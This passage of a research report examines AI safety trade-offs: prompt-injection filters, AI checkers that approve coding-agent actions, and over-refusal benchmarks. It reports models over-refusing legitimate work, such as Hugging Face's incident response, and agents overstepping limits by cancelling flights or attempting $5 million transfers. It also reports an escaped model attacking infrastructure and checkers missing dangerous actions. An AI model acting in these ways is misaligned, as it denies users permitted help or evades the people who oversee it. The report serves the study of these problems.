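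This was an unusually hard test for CaMeL, since every task was the kind a fixed program handles worst. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, because agents that asked would stop and fail the task. In practice, a company could let the user approve a revised plan. How much it would lose by using CaMeL depends mainly on how many of its tasks are predictable from the start, as about 94% of AgentDojo's are.

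Filters can stop an agent from completing even predictable tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that the newer model DeepSeek-v4-Pro completed 89.5% of AgentDojo tasks without PIGuard and 54.4% with it. A standard attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against the unprotected model. PIGuard reduced that to zero, but attacks generated to test the defence still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A company using the filter would lose more than a third of the completed tasks for modest protection.

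A better checker can recover much of this loss. *CT0* (2026), a paper about a cybersecurity model, reports a test on 32 AgentDojo tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 23 tasks, and 16 of 64 attacks succeeded. One guard reduced the successful attacks to 4 but also reduced the completed tasks to 13. With another guard, 2 attacks succeeded and the agent completed 22 tasks. The test was small, but it suggests that the ten tasks lost with the first guard were lost mostly because of its poor judgement, not because security required it.

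### False alarms in deployed coding agents

Anthropic and OpenAI now use AI models to approve or reject some of their coding agents' actions. Both companies wanted to spare users from approving each action by hand, which people tend to do without looking closely.

Anthropic's checker reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve something dangerous. A fast first stage tends towards blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flags. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

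| Checker | Harmless actions blocked | Unauthorised actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a run of 200 checked actions has a 45% chance of producing no false alarms. A 200-step task usually involves fewer than 200 checks, because reading files and editing the project do not require them. A false alarm also rarely ends the task, since the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to proceed. After three rejections in a row or 20 in a session, the system asks the user to step in.

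Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included at least one rejection. Some of these rejections were presumably correct, so this figure is not the false-alarm rate.

OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox, so it wrongly rejected at most 0.9% of them. Of all Codex's actions, 99.93% went ahead. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer rejected seven. Codex found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. At a rate of three stops per 10,000 actions, about 94% of 200-action tasks would run without an interruption.

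Codex also stops after three rejections in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. If a reviewer wrongly rejected 0.9% of requests at random, the chance of it wrongly rejecting any given three in a row would be about 1 in 1.4 million. So when Codex stops, the agent has probably kept trying something it shouldn't, or the reviewer has kept misjudging the same kind of harmless action. The user can then allow one specific action once, which fixes a single mistake without relaxing the rule.

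Both checkers have low false-alarm rates, but they also miss some dangerous actions. OpenAI's reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Whether this is good enough depends on the alternative. In Anthropic's own study, its checker blocked 89% of planted dangerous commands, while 1,053 paid testers approving commands by hand caught 13.6%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

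None of these rates measures how much a checker would disrupt harmless work if it had to guard against a deliberately hostile model. Anthropic tuned its checker for agents that overstep or make honest mistakes, and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating theirs as protection from a model that hides its intentions. Overseers who feared such a model would presumably want a stricter checker. The first stage of Anthropic's checker is stricter when used alone, but a run of 20 harmless actions would pass it without a false alarm only 17% of the time, and it would still miss some dangerous actions.

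## Over-refusal in language models and agents

A language model can refuse a harmless request even when no separate checker blocks it. Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program, but a model trained to refuse violent requests may refuse this one too. Researchers use the term over-refusal for refusing a request or task that the model should have carried out. They have measured it for several years, so their results are the best data on how often AI systems withhold safe actions. These refusals may or may not result from anything like worst-case reasoning.

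### How researchers measure over-refusal

Researchers usually test for over-refusal with a list of requests that sound dangerous but are not. They send the requests to a model and count the refusals, often by searching the replies for phrases such as "I cannot". Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used five such lists in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*. The oldest, XSTest, dates from 2023 and has 250 requests that people wrote and experts checked. For OR-Bench, from 2024, a language model generated the requests from a list of alarming words and other models verified them. The version that Lu and colleagues used has 1,319 requests.

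A model's measured over-refusal rate depends heavily on the list of test requests. After a standard round of safety training, the small model Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the requests on one list and 34% of those in OR-Bench. Ordinary users would see a different rate, because few of them send requests designed to sound dangerous.

A model that answers everything would get a perfect score on these lists of harmless requests, so developers also have to test it on harmful ones. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the report Anthropic published with the model in 2026, has separate evaluations for harmful and harmless requests. The card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 describes "very low rates of over-refusal" on topics related to Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias.

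These descriptions apply to the model, but the filters around it can also block users' requests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with classifiers, which are smaller AI models, blocking almost all biology queries. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, and it expects its classifiers to keep blocking some harmless uses. These classifiers raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they trigger more easily than those of the less capable Opus 5. A model can therefore have a low over-refusal score even though many requests to it are blocked in some fields.

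### Agents that do not know when to stop

An agent may wrongly abandon a task, or it may continue with one it should have abandoned. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) tests for both mistakes with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in only one detail. The agent should act in one version, but in the other the detail gives it a reason to refuse or ask a question, for example because two records contradict each other or a necessary tool has failed. The agent gets credit only if it handles both versions correctly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't expect more than 25%.

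The 17 models averaged 45.7%, and none reached 60%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%. The tests did not include newer models such as Claude Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra.

Acting too readily was the more common mistake. On average, the agents passed 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should stop. Some failures on the first set of tasks were not over-refusals, since an agent can also fail by using its tools badly. Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at stopping (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%).

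Skill at the tasks did not help the agents recognise when to stop. If the two abilities were unrelated, an agent with the average scores would pass both versions of a task about 48% of the time, and the actual rate was close to this. Most models were slightly less likely to pass one version of a task if they passed the other.

The agents were no more careful when an action would change something. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that required such an action and 61.8% of those that required only information. The lunar rover, by contrast, reserved its strictest checks for irreversible steps. Seven models cancelled a flight before detecting that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Three tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account held too little money.

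### How added caution spreads to harmless tasks

Developers can easily make an agent refuse more harmful tasks, but it is harder to do this without making it refuse harmless ones too. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 with and without a safety prompt and a tool for refusing tasks. Without these additions, neither model refused any of the harmful tasks in AgentHarm, a set of tests for agents. With them, both refused more than 90%, but GPT-4o also refused 19% of the harmless tasks and GPT-5 refused 24%.

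The harmless tasks in AgentHarm differ from the harmful ones only in intent. On a different benchmark, the two models still completed 93% and 99% of the harmless tasks with the additions, so the new refusals were mostly of tasks that resembled harmful ones.

Earlier refusals can also affect later tasks. Sun, Liu and Weng (2026), in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, placed scripted refusals of harmful requests in an agent's conversation history and then gave it ordinary work. The table shows how often seven open-weight models wrongly refused that work.

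| Model | No earlier refusals | After 20 earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 5.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 6.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 15.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.8% | 1.8% |

A user who has just made 20 harmful requests may have a bad reason for the next one, so some extra suspicion might be reasonable. But the models reacted very differently to similar histories, so the history alone can't justify the result. The refusals also didn't reliably make the agents safer. On AgentHarm, the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3-30B-A3B handled safely fell from 63% to 22% after the 20 refusals.

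Sun and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on 18,749 examples that mixed refusals of harmful tasks with ordinary tool use. After training, the model safely handled 91.4% of harmful requests at the start of a conversation, up from 44.1%. But its accuracy on a test of long, harmless tool-using tasks fell from 64% to 17%, because it largely stopped using its tools. On a simpler test, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 64.8%.

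### When models refuse to help defenders

Computer security has the clearest examples of over-refusal with serious consequences, because defenders have to handle the same programs and commands as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) studied 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% on average, counting vague advice as a refusal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

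The models most often refused the tasks that mattered most in an attack. They refused 43.8% of requests about making a system harder to break into and 34.3% of requests about analysing malicious software, but none about reading logs.

The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. These percentages imply that only about 118 requests contained such words and that they accounted for about 36 of the 291 refusals, so reacting to these words cannot explain most of the refusals. When Campbell and colleagues tried to predict which requests the models had refused, a predictor that used only these words and claims of authorisation did little better than chance. One that used a numerical summary of each request's meaning did much better, which suggests that the models refused requests because they resembled harmful ones overall.

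Models refused more often when a request said the work was authorised. They refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned the competition or the defending team, and 11.6% of the others. Some of this difference could be because people explain themselves more when a request sounds suspicious. But when Campbell and colleagues removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the explanations themselves caused some of the refusals. The paper's most striking figure, a 50% refusal rate for requests with both an alarming word and a claim of authorisation, seems to be based on only about ten requests.

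Over-refusal persists in newer models. In July 2026, an autonomous system of AI agents broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune (2026) described it as apparently one of the first real attacks of this kind. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The company wrote that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It then ran the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days.

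In *The safety penalty*, an article for the security company Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that defenders can't tolerate such refusals during an attack. Bianco reports that the attacker was an unreleased OpenAI model that had escaped from a test OpenAI was running without its guardrails. Hugging Face could switch models quickly because its business is hosting open-weight models, but most organisations lack that expertise. Bianco also says that the switch delayed the response, though Hugging Face's account does not mention a delay.

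Bianco concludes that defenders increasingly accept restrictions without getting a better model in return, since open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. The gap still matters in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind. Hugging Face concludes more modestly that defenders should have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. It adds that its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

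### Harmful tasks that models accept once they have tools

A model that over-refuses in conversation may still act unsafely when it has tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five open-weight models matching requests with and without tools, in finance, healthcare, education and law. They counted a tool call as unsafe if it broke a fixed rule, for example by requesting protected data or leaving out a required approval. Of the harmful requests that a model refused in conversation, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools.

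Command R 7B had the lowest rate partly because it used tools less often. It used a tool for only 11% of harmful requests and 40% of harmless ones, while Llama-3.1-70B used tools for 83% of harmless requests. Command R 7B was not especially good at telling safe calls from unsafe ones, since every call it made in response to a harmful request was unsafe.

Gupta and colleagues then looked inside each model for a pattern of activity associated with refusal. The pattern was usually weaker when tools were available. Strengthening it could almost eliminate unsafe calls, but only at levels that also suppressed harmless tool use or spoiled the model's output. Safety instructions worked better in some models. They cut the share of refused requests that led to unsafe calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

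More capable models have a milder version of this problem. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that can process images. Every model was more likely to fail to refuse harmful requests when it had access to tools such as zooming and text recognition, with an average increase of 5.7 percentage points. The failure rate rose from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4.

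Failures became more common as the model made more tool calls, and repeating the user's request just before the final answer reduced them. Takehi and colleagues think the harmful request may lose its influence as other material accumulates after it. The information from the tools does not seem to be the main cause, since a fake zoom tool that returned the original picture led to almost the same failure rate as a real one.

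### Whether a worst case explains these refusals

In one respect, a language model is in the same position as the server agent. It usually can't verify who sent a prompt, so its worst-case set would contain everyone who might send exactly those words. The model has to give them all the same answer, so a worst-case rule would base that answer on the most dangerous sender. For example, an attacker could have submitted the same commands as Hugging Face, and the guardrails could not tell the two apart. A rule that had to be safe for every sender would have blocked the company too.

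A refusal like this does not prove that anyone used a worst-case rule, however. Suppose 10,000 people send the same prompt, and ten of them are attackers. Each honest person gains 1 from an answer, and each attacker uses it to do extra harm H. Answering everyone is better overall if

9,990 > 10H,

which means that H must be below 999. A worst-case rule with a low limit would refuse even if H were 100, because of the ten attackers. If H were a million, as it might be for help with a biological weapon, an ordinary average would also favour refusing. The two rules disagree only about moderate harms and very unlikely attackers.

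Only the harm that the answer adds counts here. If attackers can get the same help from an open-weight model, H may be close to zero, however much damage they do. Minimax regret similarly ignores losses that no available action can prevent. Anthropic reasons this way about biology when it asks whether Fable 5 would give a malicious person capabilities they could not find elsewhere.

The effect of claiming authorisation is harder to reconcile with a worst-case assumption. Anyone can claim to belong to the defending team, so a rule that covers every possible sender should ignore the claim and has no reason to become stricter. A model might become stricter if it had learned that attackers often make such claims, but it would then be estimating what kind of person is likely to be writing. Campbell and colleagues suggest this learned association as one explanation. Another is that a justification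 draws attention to how sensitive the request is.

The analogy doesn't hold at all for the question about stopping a Python process. Nobody could do serious harm with ordinary instructions for stopping a program, so answering would be permissible even under the worst assumptions about the sender. The model has a permissible action and fails to recognise it. This is a little like a safety filter failing to certify a safe manoeuvre, except that the model, unlike the filter, doesn't search for a proof that the action is safe.

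Lu and colleagues trace such refusals to the way models learn. When training teaches a model to refuse a harmful prompt x, the probability that it refuses another prompt x′ changes roughly in proportion to a measure of similarity:

ΔP(refuse x′) ∝ K(x′, x).

K measures how strongly training on one prompt affects the model's response to another. Lu and colleagues found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded similar. It stayed high throughout ordinary safety training, so refusals of both kinds of prompt rose together. In one model, the probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form reached about 10% for part of the training, a result that no calculation of possible harm would produce.

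The experiments with tools support the same conclusion. Giving a model tools adds ways for a harmful request to do damage, so a worst-case rule should be at least as strict with tools as without them, but the models became less strict. Unlike a sound checker, a language model that refuses harmless requests may also accept harmful ones. Over-refusal is therefore good evidence of how excessive caution harms users, but much weaker evidence of how large a permissible set a real worst-case guarantee would leave.

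### Teaching models to tell requests apart

When a model refuses harmless requests because it confuses them with harmful ones, better training can help without relaxing any safety standard. Lu and colleagues added a step called contrastive training before ordinary safety training. It teaches the model to represent harmful prompts differently from similar-sounding harmless ones, and it adjusts only the model's earlier layers. When the model later learns to refuse the harmful prompts, it refuses fewer of the harmless ones.

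| Model | OR-Bench requests answered, ordinary training | With contrastive step | Safe replies to harmful requests, ordinary training | With contrastive step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% | 71% | 95% | 94% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59% | 85% | 93% | 91% |

The extra step more than halved over-refusal on OR-Bench in the two larger models and lowered safety by at most two percentage points. It also slightly reduced their scores on some general knowledge tests, and a model used as a judge picked the replies of the ordinarily trained versions slightly more often. All three models are small, and Lu and colleagues do not establish whether the method works as well on larger ones.

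Agents can learn through practice which tasks to refuse. Agarwal and colleagues trained four open-weight models to plan, optionally check the plan for danger, and then act or refuse. Another model compared complete attempts at the same task and picked the safer and more appropriate one, so it could choose a good attempt over an unnecessary refusal. The results depended on how each model behaved before training. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been too compliant, refused 87% of harmful tasks after training. Phi-4, which had been too cautious, refused 56% fewer harmless tasks but became somewhat less safe.

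Sun and colleagues found a method that needs no training. They had each agent complete ordinary tasks before it faced a harmful one. After 20 such tasks, all seven models avoided harm more often, by 9 to 52 percentage points, and their average ability to use tools hardly changed. Five to ten tasks provided much of the benefit. The method makes agents more cautious about harmful requests without scripted refusals, so developers could use it in place of measures that cause over-refusal, though it does not correct an agent that already refuses too much.

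### Limiting which senders count

Even with better recognition, developers have to decide how much weight to give the most dangerous sender when a request really could help an attacker. In the constitution that it published in January 2026 and uses to train its Claude models, Anthropic says that excessive caution has real downsides and is not a safe default. It asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message and to choose the best response across all of them. Claude should decline some requests even if only one sender in a million could use the answer to do great harm. When the possible harm is small or the benefits are large, it can help even if most senders have bad intentions.

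This replaces a single worst case with something close to an average, except for a few especially dangerous kinds of help, which the constitution forbids outright. The constitution also states that Claude is not the only safeguard against misuse, so Claude need not act as if every mistake would lead to disaster. The approach depends on the model judging who is likely to be asking, and the experiments on claims of authorisation suggest that models have not always done this well.

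*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more explicit way to decide which security requests to refuse. It rates a request on how much it would contribute to an attack, how dangerous that attack would be, how technically complex the request is, how much it would help defenders and how often legitimate users would make it. Because the ratings depend on the technical content and not on the user's stated intentions, a claim of authorisation neither helps an attacker who makes it falsely nor counts against a defender who makes it truthfully.

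Vetted access directly changes who could be sending a request. A company checks who someone is and what work they do, then gives them a model with looser safeguards. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted biologists access to several Claude models with more permissive biology safeguards. Security organisations and biomedical researchers can also apply for Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone but has stronger safeguards in these fields.

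In the example with ten attackers among 10,000 senders, suppose vetting excluded nine attackers and no honest users. Answering would then be better overall as long as H was below 9,990, instead of 999. Vetting does not reduce H, so it may still be right to withhold the most dangerous help from people who have passed.

Vetting also takes time, which a company under attack does not have, so it would have helped Hugging Face only if the company had obtained access beforehand. An intruder who steals a vetted user's login could also get the same help. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did harvest login credentials, but these were for the company's own systems, not for an AI service.

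### Giving people something better than a refusal

Other remedies keep the worst-case assumption but improve the model's response when a request fails the check. OpenAI introduced one such method, safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had trained earlier models to decide from the user's request whether to comply or refuse. The newer method instead scores the model's answer and rewards the model for being as helpful as it can within the safety rules.

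The reward multiplies a score for safety by a score for helpfulness. Suppose someone asks about igniting fireworks, which could be for a display or for a bomb. A full answer might score 0.1 for safety and 1 for helpfulness, and a flat refusal might score the reverse, so either would earn a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principles and points to professional standards, but leaves out the dangerous details, might score 0.9 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, for a reward of 0.54. Training therefore favors this kind of answer.

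In OpenAI's comparisons, the method made models safer on requests with both good and bad uses and more helpful overall, and the remaining mistakes were less serious. The method adds an action to the permissible set, between answering in full and refusing. This works best when a partial answer is useful. A general explanation may satisfy someone who wants to understand a disease, but general advice about malicious software would not have told Hugging Face which of its credentials the attacker had touched.

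Anthropic instead sends a blocked request to a weaker model. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Opus 5 answers it. Opus 5 knows less biology, so it can give an attacker less help, but it can still give capable replies to everyday questions. Anthropic thought this fallback would let it accept a very broad filter at launch and release Fable 5 weeks or months earlier.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what Fable 5's biology classifier should block, described harmless uses in more detail and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, about 85% fewer biology requests were sent to the weaker model, Opus 5, and the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research. Much of the original safety margin had therefore come from blocking requests that a better classifier could recognise as harmless, such as questions about symptoms or laboratory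 results. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable 5 remained unsuitable for professional biology research.

A weaker model is a good fallback only if it can do the job and is safe to use. Professional researchers may need the abilities it lacks. An attacker may also trigger the switch on purpose, as hadad warned. A mid-task fallback therefore needs its own safety check. Falling back is still much milder than the lockout of November 2026, since the user keeps access to the system and gets some help.

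Developers can also let the model answer and look for misuse afterwards. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia et al., 2026) describes a method in which Claude assesses each conversation right after responding. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

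Even a rate that low produces many mistakes when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the method caught 78% of those, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and 9,990 false ones. Refusing every flagged request would have denied help to thousands of honest users. Sending the flags to reviewers instead takes staff time, though the priority scores help reviewers decide where to start. Because review happens after the model has answered, it suits misuse that a company can stop by closing an account after several attempts, but it can't replace a filter where one answer could do irreversible harm.
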